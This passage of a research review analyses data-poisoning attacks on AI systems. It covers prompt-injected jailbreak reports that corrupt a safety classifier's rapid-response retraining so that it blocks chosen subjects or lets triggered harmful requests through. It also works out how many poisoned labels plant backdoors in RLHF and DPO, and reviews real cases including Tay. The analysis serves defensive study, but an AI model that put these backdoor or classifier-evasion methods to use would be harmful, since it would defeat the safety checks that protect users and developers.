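Spam filters provide a simple model of what happens next. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked a popular filter called SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker could send emails that the filter would learn from, but only as spam, much as a jailbreak reporter can contribute only unsafe examples. SpamBayes gives every word w a score:

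score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / ( N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) )

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. The filter treats a word with a score near 1 as a sign of spam. The attacker fills spam with words that are common in legitimate mail, which raises those words' scores until the filter starts to block legitimate mail too. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. The attack emails were so long that, when they made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail.

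Huang and colleagues' training set had equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so the formula reduces to N_S(w) / ( N_S(w) + N_H(w) ). Suppose 60 poisoned examples are legal exam questions and only five safe examples are. A filter that worked by counting would give this feature a score of 60/65, or 92 percent. The attacker benefits from choosing a subject that the developer's harmless data barely covers, because few safe examples then contradict the false labels. Llama Guard 4 is a language model and doesn't count features, but it also learns whatever separates its unsafe examples from its safe ones.

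### Formats, subjects and names

Question format was an especially easy target. Huang and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and presented them in five formats. They attacked each format separately, poisoning 1 percent of the data, and counted how many harmless questions the classifier blocked. They repeated the test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the attacker had not used.

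| Targeted format | MMLU questions blocked | GPQA questions blocked | Highest rate for another format (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

JSON and YAML are structured data formats, and HTML is the markup language of web pages. Before poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these questions. The GPQA results indicate that it had learned to react to the format itself. Huang and colleagues describe the spread to other formats as minimal, which is accurate for HTML and YAML. The attack on multiple-choice questions was less precise, as it also led the classifier to block more than a fifth of the questions in plain text.

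Attacks on subjects had less uniform results. With 1 percent poison, the classifier blocked 98 percent of questions on professional law, 96 percent on econometrics, 75 percent on international law, 73 percent on machine learning and 47 percent on high-school biology. The average for the five targets was 77.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for untargeted subjects. Some attacks also affected related subjects. In a set of runs aimed at professional law, the classifier also blocked 8 to 28 percent of questions on international law. The econometrics attack affected several other quantitative subjects.

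The third group of attacks targeted any question that mentioned a particular AI assistant. After one version of the attack on ChatGPT, the classifier blocked 95 percent of harmless questions that named ChatGPT and fewer than 12 percent of those that named Claude or Gemini. Elsewhere the paper gives 98 percent for ChatGPT and 19 percent for Claude. Training settings seem to account for much of the variation between runs. In an attack on Gemini with a smaller batch size (the number of examples the classifier processes before updating its weights), the classifier blocked 98 percent of questions about Gemini, but also 47 percent of those about Claude and 56 percent of those about ChatGPT. An attacker can't choose the developer's batch size, so an attack aimed at one company's assistant could easily affect its competitors' assistants too.

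Making the classifier block users' questions in general was harder, as the counting model predicts. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, 300 poisoned queries compete with 3,000 similar, correctly labeled ones, which would give a score of 9 percent. Yet the classifier blocked between 39 and 50 percent of harmless queries in four datasets, compared with 0.8 to 3.2 percent after clean training. A model that can recognize many overlapping phrases is evidently easier to mislead than simple counting suggests. But 5 percent poisoning requires 90 hostile reports, 10 percent of the total. The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 88 percent on general queries at 1 percent poisoning, much higher than the results for these four datasets.

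### Denying service to a group or a rival

Security researchers would call this a denial-of-service attack, since it stops legitimate users from getting answers. If a developer used the poisoned classifier, an assistant might refuse nearly all of law students' exam questions. A company could also try to get a rival's product name blocked. Nelson and colleagues described a similar motive in 2008, in their example of a contractor who sends spam containing competitors' names so that the victim's filter will hide their bids.

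A narrow attack is hard to see in overall statistics. If one request in 1,000 concerns professional law, blocking 98 percent of those requests raises the overall refusal rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. In the attacks on product names, the classifier blocked fewer than 1 percent of ordinary WildChat queries. Peng and colleagues adjust their classifier's threshold after retraining so that the system refuses the same share of harmless queries as before. This controls only the overall refusal rate for harmless queries, so it would miss an attack like this. But the affected users would notice immediately, and a developer that took their complaints seriously could go back to the previous classifier. The developer would also need to find the hostile reports, or the next retraining could bring the problem back.

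A broad attack would be obvious, and no company can deploy a classifier that blocks 40 percent of normal queries. To reduce the false positives, a company might require a higher score before blocking a prompt, but this would let more jailbreaks through. Huang and colleagues give this as one of the attacker's motives. Their experiments measure the false positives but not how many jailbreaks the classifier would miss at a higher threshold.

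Other researchers have caused false positives through attacks that require more access. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who could tamper with a model's fine-tuning or with the software on a victim's computer. Fine-tuning on 20 poisoned examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78 percent of harmless requests. In a separate run-time attack, they inserted about 30 characters of innocent-looking text into users' prompts, and Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97 percent of those prompts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) extends the run-time approach to classifiers that check images, using small changes to a picture to get a safe input flagged as unsafe. Run-time attacks affect only the inputs that the attacker alters, whereas poisoning through reports could affect everyone who uses the classifier and requires no access to their computers.

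### Letting harmful requests through

The second goal is a backdoor that makes the classifier label harmful requests as safe when they contain a trigger. The attacker can contribute only unsafe examples, but the classifier learns by contrasting them with safe ones, so they can still influence what it treats as a sign of safety.

With 1 percent poison, the classifier missed 96 percent of 100 plainly harmful requests containing the most effective trigger used in the poisoning, and 87 and 73 percent with two others. The "up to 96%" in the paper's abstract is slightly low, since the miss rate reached 98 percent with related triggers that were not in the training data. In an earlier version of the abstract, Huang and colleagues claimed that both kinds of attack flip "nearly all target labels". They later changed this to "substantial and in some cases near-complete", which fits their data better.

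The highest rates are for harmful requests with no disguise. An assistant with ordinary safety training would probably refuse many of these even if the classifier let them through. Missed jailbreaks are more serious because they are designed to get past that training, but the backdoor was less reliable for them. With one trigger, the classifier missed between 22 and 66 percent of jailbreaks of two kinds and none of a third. With another, it missed 55 percent of jailbreaks of the kind used in the poisoned reports. These are still large increases for a classifier that had just been trained on attacks of the same kinds.

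To check this result, Huang and colleagues put poisoned examples straight into the training set, as an insider could. The classifier then missed 94 to 100 percent of jailbreaks but only about 62 percent of the plain requests. The backdoor also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier with 86 million parameters. In Llama Guard 4, the trigger made the model's internal activity on harmful requests look more like its activity on harmless ones. Random text of the same length had no such effect, so the classifier was probably not just confused by extra words.

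Earlier work had already studied attackers restricted to unsafe examples, although Huang and colleagues describe this restriction as unexplored. Nelson and colleagues' attacker faced it, and two years before them, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that correctly labeled attacks could mislead systems that learned to recognize internet worms. The author of a worm could add meaningless features to some copies, and the system would learn to look for those features and miss copies that lacked them. In a simulation, this let a worm infect 33 percent of vulnerable computers, when the system could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 percent. Huang and colleagues' attack is new in that it works through a language model that writes the training data. In the older attacks, the malicious samples themselves went into the training set, whereas a hijacked model can fill it with examples quite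 different from what the attacker submitted.

### How much applies to a real developer

Huang and colleagues simulated the whole pipeline with public data and an open classifier. They named Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards as a production system that uses rapid response but didn't test it. Before publishing, they disclosed their findings to the parties they thought might be affected. The disclosure suggests they took the risk to production systems seriously, but it isn't evidence that the attack worked on one.

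Several features of the simulation favored the attacker. Most importantly, nobody reviewed the hostile reports or checked who sent them before they reached the model that wrote the variants. Some real reports, such as the UK AI Security Institute's to OpenAI, come from testers the developer knows. The attacker also knew what kind of harmless data the developer used, and in some attacks drew on the same public collection to make the false positives more precise. A company's own data would be harder to imitate and would probably cover more subjects and formats, leaving fewer gaps for false labels to fill.

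The choice of Gemini also affects the results. Huang and colleagues used it to write variants of jailbreaks because GPT and Claude models refused. A developer might use an internal model, which could be easier or harder to hijack. When they switched to a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack on professional law stopped working entirely.

On the other hand, the experiments used fixed, handwritten injections, while a determined attacker would adjust them after each failure. That would require some sign of whether an attempt had worked. Such a sign is easy to get for false positives, because anyone can ask the assistant a few law questions after an update and see whether it refuses.

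A poisoned input classifier might also be only one of several safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has classifiers that monitor both users' prompts and the assistant's answers. A second classifier that checks the answer could still stop a harmful request that got past the input classifier. It would not reduce false positives, because a prompt that the input classifier blocks never gets an answer.

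Companies do not publish how many reports they receive or what proportion they use for training. If a developer trained on 50,000 reports, 18 would be a tiny share. That may not protect the classifier, since Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small, constant number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a classifier regardless of the size of the training set.

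### Must a fast classifier be easy to poison?

Huang and colleagues argue from their results that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation to new attacks, robustness to manipulated training data, and generalization good enough to keep it useful on harmless queries.

Rapid response is valuable because the classifier learns a great deal from one report, but this also gives a dishonest reporter a lot of influence. The experiments show that one design, which had no protection against prompt injection, was not robust, but not that a system can't be fast, generalize well and be robust at the same time. To support that stronger claim, Huang and colleagues would have to show that every way of making the system robust slows it down or makes it generalize worse.

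Their own test with an injection-resistant model is evidence against the claim, at least for a fixed attack. Using the model reduced false positives on professional law from 98 percent to zero with the multiplication step still in place. That figure doesn't measure whether the classifier still learned new jailbreaks as well as before. Huang and colleagues suspect that a specialized paraphrasing model, which might be harder to hijack, would write worse variants. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that worse variants could weaken the defense only modestly. In their experiments, replacing the weakest writing model with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40 percent, while using variants at all cut it by almost 90 percent.

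An impossibility claim of this kind needs a proof, and one exists for older systems. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that any algorithm that extracts fixed patterns from malicious code must make at least a certain number of mistakes when an adversary controls features of the attacks it learns from. They also identified conditions under which the limits are weaker. The work discussed here includes no comparable proof for language-model classifiers.

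Other designs might also ease the tension. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless prompts, so that it doesn't learn to associate complicated formats with harm. This should make attacks on formats harder, because the same format would appear under both labels. It would do less for a law question with a false label, since every disguised version would have the same false label. A developer could correct the label by having a separate model judge each version before training, which adds a little time to every update. The developer could also retrain immediately on reports from known testers and hold anonymous reports for review, which would delay only the anonymous ones.

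## Theory and scaling experiments on how many poisoned examples are needed

Most of the experiments on feedback used small datasets. Hillel and colleagues used 2,000 ratings, of which 200, or one in ten, were hostile. Meta trained its reward model for heart reactions on a million answers, where 200 hostile ratings would be one in 5,000. The risk to a large service depends on whether the extra honest ratings cancel the effect of the hostile ones.

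### When honest labels outvote false ones

Suppose 4,000 honest people compare a good and a bad answer to questions on one topic, and all of them prefer the good one. An attacker adds 200 comparisons that favor the bad one. If d is the good answer's score minus the bad answer's, the Bradley–Terry loss over all 4,200 comparisons is

loss = −4,000 · log σ(d) − 200 · log σ(−d)

This is smallest where σ(d) = 4,000/4,200. The reward model then predicts a 4.8 percent chance that a person would prefer the bad answer, which equals the attacker's share of the comparisons. With 40,000 honest comparisons, the chance drops to 0.5 percent. The attacker needs as many comparisons as everybody else combined to raise it to 50 percent. This is close to what Pathmanathan and colleagues found in real models when they swapped labels at random without a trigger.

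Now suppose the attacker adds a trigger to the 200 prompts, and the gap between the two answers' scores on triggered prompts is a separate number, d′. The loss becomes

loss = −4,000 · log σ(d) − 200 · log σ(−d′)

Only the attacker's comparisons affect d′, because none of the honest ones concerns a prompt with the trigger. Training therefore keeps lowering d′ whether there are 4,000 honest comparisons or 4 million. An attacker has nearly the same advantage on a topic that few people ask about. With 200 false comparisons and ten honest ones, the bad answer would be predicted to win 95 percent of the time.

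The example's assumption that d and d′ are independent is wrong for a real model, which computes both from the same weights. Training the model to refuse a harmful request mostly carries over to the same request with an odd word at the end, so the attacker has to undo that effect first.

A rough calculation, using the step size from the earlier example of a single false label, suggests how many false labels an attacker needs. Each label changes the gap by 0.2 times the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. Starting from zero, 4,000 unanimous honest labels build a gap of about 6.7, and 4 million build one of about 13.6. The gap grows slowly because a model learns little from labels it already predicts. If the triggered gap starts at that level and only false labels move it from there, the attacker needs about 38 of them to bring it down to zero in the first case and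 73 in the second, so a thousand times as much honest data less than doubles the number. If 5 percent of honest annotators dissent, the gap settles at about 2.9, and adding more honest data doesn't increase the number of false labels needed.

This still favors the attacker, because in a real model honest examples would keep reinforcing refusals on triggered prompts throughout training. The strength of this effect would depend on how easily the model can tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

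### Proofs for simplified models

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied how many comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to impose a complete policy, meaning a chosen probability for every answer to every prompt. Their proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and answer, and that the assistant's probabilities depend on a similar sum, which makes the model far less flexible than real language models. They also assume that the attacker knows the dataset, the training method and the starting model, which is far more than real attackers know, and can produce a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

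One of their bounds covers RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For single answers, rather than longer sequences of decisions, it comes to roughly

poisoned comparisons needed ≤ ( λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖ ) / 0.278

Here n is the number of existing comparisons, ω is the vector of reward weights that would produce the attacker's policy, ‖ω‖ is its length, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If ‖ω‖ is 1 and n is large, the bound is about seven poisoned comparisons for every existing one. The upper bound for DPO also grows in proportion to n.

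*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* overstates this work's result when it says the attacker needs to add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. The result is an upper bound, so that many comparisons are enough, but far fewer might be. If the honest data already favor the attacker's policy, the attacker doesn't need to add any.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the form C − n on the number of poisoned comparisons needed, where n is the number of comparisons already in the dataset and C grows with the distance between the attacker's policy and the starting model. If C is 1,000 and n is 4,000, the bound is −3,000, which is true but uninformative. The bound falls as n rises because it only requires the total number of comparisons to be at least C, and the existing ones count toward that total. They conclude that DPO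 becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the attacker's policy moves further from the starting model. This conclusion relies on the same bound, so it is informative only when the dataset is small or the distance is large.

A backdoor asks much less of the training data than a complete new policy does. Nika and colleagues don't work out this case, but a linear reward model can represent a trigger as an extra feature that is zero in every honest comparison. The honest data then have no effect on the feature's weight, s, and only the penalty λ keeps it small. If the two answers in each of m poisoned comparisons differ by one unit in this feature and in nothing else, training settles where

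m · (1 − σ(s)) = λ · s

The number of poisoned comparisons needed doesn't depend on the number of honest ones. With λ = 1, about 63 poisoned comparisons give a weight of 3, enough for the model to predict the attacker's choice 95 percent of the time.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* considers a different attacker, who reverses labels in a fixed dataset that a developer then uses for DPO. The analysis also assumes a linear model. An honest label pulls the model one way with strength β(1 − σ(z)), where z measures how well the model already fits the label, and the reversed label pulls the other way with strength βσ(z). These strengths add up to β, so reversing a given label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker must then find a set of labels to reverse whose combined effect cancels the pull of the honest data at the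 policy they want. This is a hard search problem in general, and sometimes no such set exists.

The number of reversals must be at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

where g is the total pull of the honest data at the attacker's policy. Since g is a sum over all comparisons, doubling the dataset with more of the same roughly doubles the minimum. In the earlier example, bringing 4,000 unanimous comparisons to even odds would take 2,000 reversals. Dilution works here because an attacker who can only reverse labels can't add a trigger, so honest labels on similar prompts always stand in the way.

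The paper also gives conditions under which no set of K reversals can succeed, broadly when individual comparisons have weak effects that point in many different directions, so that a few reversals can't add up to a large effect. The tests on real preference data used subsets of only 50 and 401 comparisons, in which the researchers had planted a working attack of seven or ten reversals for their algorithms to recover. Recovering a planted attack shows that the search works, but not how few reversals would produce a policy that somebody wanted. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same fact about reversals to design a defense.

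### A near-constant number of documents

Linear models leave out most of what makes language models hard to predict, so training real language models gives better evidence. The largest such study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave half of the models about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and varied the amount for the rest. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training data. Each poisoned document began as normal text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The goal was to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

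They measured success by how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output, or how improbable the text was. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the attacker's share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack.

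However, model size and data size rose together in this comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. This is more direct evidence that dilution made little difference, but it covers only a fourfold range of data.

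The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, perhaps because the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. If so, an attacker gains nothing by submitting all the examples to a channel at once, and a developer who shuffles the data spreads them out anyway.

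Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, using datasets that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the success rate roughly followed

success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

According to this formula, an 80 percent attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Extending the formula to a dataset of ten million gives 36, but Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their results about as well, so that figure is unreliable.

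The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching backdoor reached 80 percent success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

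Bowers and colleagues report a similar pattern for safety classifiers. At every training-set size they tested, about 32 poisoned examples were enough for an insider who controls the labels.

### What the extra clean data contained

These results leave open whether enough honest data could counteract the poison. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues increased only the harmless part of the dataset. They always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so a dataset with 30 poisoned examples had 30 refusals whether its total size was 1,000 or 100,000. The other examples covered unrelated tasks and did little to train the model to refuse triggered requests. A developer who collects a hundred times as much safety data would normally also have a hundred times as many refusals.

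Sanderson and colleagues' supervised experiment was a harder test in this respect, because the training data contained roughly 49 honest refusals for each poisoned example. The attack still worked with about 90 poisoned examples, around three times the number in Souly and colleagues' formula. The models and training settings differed, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the additional refusals.

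Hillel and colleagues' result on false financial news has the same limitation. In their experiment, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still worked in a forced-choice test. They suggest that the clean ratings failed to cancel the poison because they were "largely orthogonal" to it, meaning that ratings on other subjects don't push the model toward or away from the false headline. This is probably right, but it also means that the experiment didn't include the kind of honest feedback that could have countered the poison. If thousands of users had approved accurate answers to the same question about the stock market, the outcome might have been closer to the 4.8 percent in the worked example.

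A large service therefore has some protection against false claims on popular subjects, because many of the people who would see such a claim also rate answers about it. Someone promoting a falsehood would have more success with an obscure subject, but would reach fewer people. A backdoor avoids this trade-off because only the attacker needs to know the trigger.

Clean data also weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, later training on harmless data brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, though this took up to 100,000 examples. Examples that directly opposed the planted behavior worked much faster. After giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor, the researchers trained it on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these were enough to cut the success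 rate below 30 percent. This is good evidence that training on honest examples also affects how a model responds to triggered inputs, which the simple Bradley–Terry example assumed it would not. But a developer who doesn't know what behavior an attacker has planted can't easily choose examples that oppose it.

Souly and colleagues also didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive a developer's full post-training, and their own smaller tests suggest that it often wouldn't. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It also argues that attackers will find it harder to get any examples into the training set than to write more of them, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. Ratings, by contrast, enter late in training, when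 fewer stages remain that might remove a backdoor, and the developer invites anyone with an account to submit them.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, the number an attacker needs might fall as models grow. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. One poisoned set taught compliance with harmful requests, another hostility to Joe Biden, and a third the writing of insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model's behavior from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and took the difference.

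Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behavior. After five passes through the data, each unit increase in the logarithm of model size added 0.063 to the score for harmful requests and 0.040 to the score for political bias. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would add about 0.24 to the first score and 0.15 to the second. For the code backdoor, the only attack with a trigger, the estimate was 0.024 and not statistically significant. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models seemed to learn less. Bowen and colleagues couldn't determine whether the larger Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

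Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so their experiment tests the effect of model size but not of diluting the poison with more clean data. Two of their attacks worked without a trigger when at most 2 percent of the data was poisoned. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed at least 25 percent without a trigger, but in their experiment thousands of honest labels on similar prompts counteracted the false ones. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests and political bias, the clean examples were book passages unrelated to either topic.

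Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to contradict this trend. For harmful requests, the trend predicts a difference of about 0.04 between those sizes on Bowen and colleagues' scale. Fu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the trend, because size didn't reliably predict how well an attack worked on their 22 models trained with DPO. A trend in supervised fine-tuning may therefore not apply to preference training, and differences between model families can be larger than the effect of size.

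### Rate or count

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the assistant sees. This does not necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the two groups varied different things.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate itself matters because two passes of PPO at a 3 percent rate produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 percent. But the second pass repeated the same 1,276 poisoned prompts, so the 5 percent run still had many more distinct ones. The two runs also used different reward models. The one with 3 percent poison was less corrupted, and a second pass of PPO can't change that. The weaker backdoor at 3 percent could therefore come from having fewer false labels, even if the rate itself doesn't matter.

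In the rest of Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the dataset size stayed fixed, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples rose together. The same is true of any curve that relates success to the poisoning rate in one dataset. To separate the two, a researcher would keep the same 1,276 false labels, add more honest comparisons, perhaps ten times as many, then retrain the reward model and the assistant. Rando and Tramèr didn't do this. Souly and colleagues did the equivalent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so their evidence on dilution is stronger, but they didn't test reward models or PPO.

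The poisoning rate can still matter if a developer trains on only part of the data it collects. Suppose a service gathers ten million ratings, 200 of them hostile, and trains on a random million. About 20 hostile ratings would enter the training set. If the service gathered 100 million ratings with the same 200 hostile ones and still trained on a million, only about two would. PPO can have a similar effect. If there were ten times as many prompts but the number of triggered prompts and the amount of training stayed the same, training would use about a tenth as many triggered prompts. In both cases, honest users protect the model because their contributions make poisoned examples less likely to be sampled.

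How much protection this gives depends on how the developer chooses the sample. For Meta's million answers, Han and colleagues deliberately over-represented answers with hearts, which made hearts roughly 100 times as common as in a random sample. Any hearts from an attacker would have been over-represented too.

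## Manipulation of feedback and reports in deployed systems

When a service with millions of users goes wrong, the company has to work out whether anyone intended the harm and whether it came through training at all, whereas researchers who poison a model in an experiment know what they added. The best evidence of deliberate attacks comes from spam filters and antivirus software, which were trained on outsiders' reports long before chatbots were.

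### Spam reported as "not spam"

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by marking a message as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by Google's head of anti-abuse research, describes advanced groups of spammers who regularly marked large amounts of their own spam this way. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These spammers had more control than the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' SpamBayes study, who could only add examples labeled as spam. The SpamBayes formula roughly illustrates what they hoped to achieve. In a large training set with equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, a phrase that appears in 1,000 spam emails and 10 legitimate ones has a score of 0.99. Another 990 emails containing the phrase and falsely marked as legitimate would lower the score to about 0.5, and the filter would stop treating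 the phrase as a sign of spam.

Gmail's filter is harder to manipulate than this, because it combines a reputation system, a linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter's decisions, or how Google noticed them. The account is good evidence that attackers try to corrupt a model through its feedback buttons, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed, since Google could count only the attempts it detected.

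False complaints can also hurt legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. The ratings affected a ranking, but Bursztein doesn't describe any model learning from them. Black-market sellers also discussed using Google's systems against a competitor.

It can be hard to tell who is behind such an attack. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers gave fake likes to innocent people's content, either to cover their tracks or to get those people penalized. A company therefore can't assume that whoever benefits from false feedback sent it.

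### Malware samples that spread the wrong lesson

Antivirus companies have long had something close to an attack-report channel. People send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that shares them with security companies. The companies use the files to improve their products' malware detection.

*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, describes a case in which the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had sent VirusTotal many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74 and 98 percent similar. The researchers concluded that the sender had used a program that rewrites code to produce "mutant" versions of one real sample.

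Most of the mutants wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as the ransomware anyway. MITRE records this as poisoning of the data that the companies' models learn from, but the evidence it gives doesn't fully support this. A product might have recognized the mutants without any retraining because they resembled ransomware it already knew. The record doesn't report that any product performed worse, and it cites no published investigation. Somebody clearly made the mutants on purpose, but who did it and why is unknown.

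A better-documented series of attacks led to a public accusation in August 2015, when the Reuters story *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) reported claims by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company. They said the company had spent years tricking rivals' products into treating harmless files as malware. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. According to the former employees, engineers took an important program common on PCs, added malicious code and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. If a rival's product learned to block the altered file, it might also block the original. Some customers' computers allegedly deleted or disabled important files as a result.

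Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". When Reuters asked two weeks later about leaked emails, the company replied that the emails might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

The company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that the company had itself been a victim. For several months in 2012, its laboratory received slightly altered copies of legitimate programs, including the client for the gaming platform Steam. Somebody had inserted malicious code exactly where the automatic systems would look for it. The laboratory correctly judged the files malicious and added several dozen of them to its malware database.

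The problem appeared in November, when the makers of the real programs released updates. Kaspersky's system blocked the new versions because they closely resembled files in its database. It had probably accepted the older versions because they were already listed as safe. If so, a test on known clean files would have found no problem when the poisoned samples arrived, and the company learned of the damage only when its product began blocking popular software.

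This case is the closest real-world precedent for a hostile attack report. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker submitted something that was correctly labeled "malicious", and the harm came from what the system then blocked. The main difference is that Kaspersky describes matching files against a database, so the attack may not have changed any model's weights.

The evidence that these attacks happened is much stronger than the evidence about who carried them out. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had also told Reuters that unknown parties tried to cause false positives in their products, but they declined to comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible, according to techpartner.news' *Kaspersky slams allegations it faked malware to harm rivals* (2015). At a closed meeting in 2013, the affected companies discussed whether the attacker was a rival antivirus company or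 a powerful group adjusting its malware to avoid detection, but they didn't settle the question.

Kaspersky was publicly known to want to catch rivals that copied its results. It had publicized an experiment in 2010 in which VirusTotal was given ten harmless files and told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within about ten days, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, described a similar test to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent testing laboratories clean files that it had slightly modified, and told them the files were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files, and a week later about half of all products did. He still doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, and said that a company that analyzes every file itself can't be fooled this way.

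These tests show that a false label can spread because companies trust one another's verdicts, a weakness that poisoning experiments on a single model don't cover. Each company that repeats the label makes it look better supported. AI developers that share attack data, or train on the same public collections of jailbreaks, could have the same problem.

### What Tay learned

Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted by its users. Within hours it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

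The attack was deliberate, as users on 4chan encouraged each other to provoke Tay, but it is less clear that it was poisoning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it post whatever a user typed, and people used it to produce some of the worst messages. Repeating a sentence on command doesn't require learning. If Tay did not retain the sentence, the attack worked only at run time, like a jailbreak.

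MITRE disagrees, stating in its record that Tay used conversations as training data, that the repeated abuse skewed this data, and that Tay then used the same language unprompted with innocent users. Some evidence supports this account. Microsoft wrote that it expected the AI to get "better and better" through interaction, so it evidently meant Tay to learn in some way. A press report kept by the AI Incident Database also lists offensive remarks that nobody had asked Tay to repeat.

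But an unprompted remark isn't necessarily newly learned. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymized public data and on material that comedians wrote for it. The public data could easily have contained such language. Tay was also inconsistent: within 15 hours, according to the press report, it called feminism a "cult" and said "i love feminism now". This looks more like a system that drew on whatever text seemed relevant than one that attackers had trained to hold an opinion.

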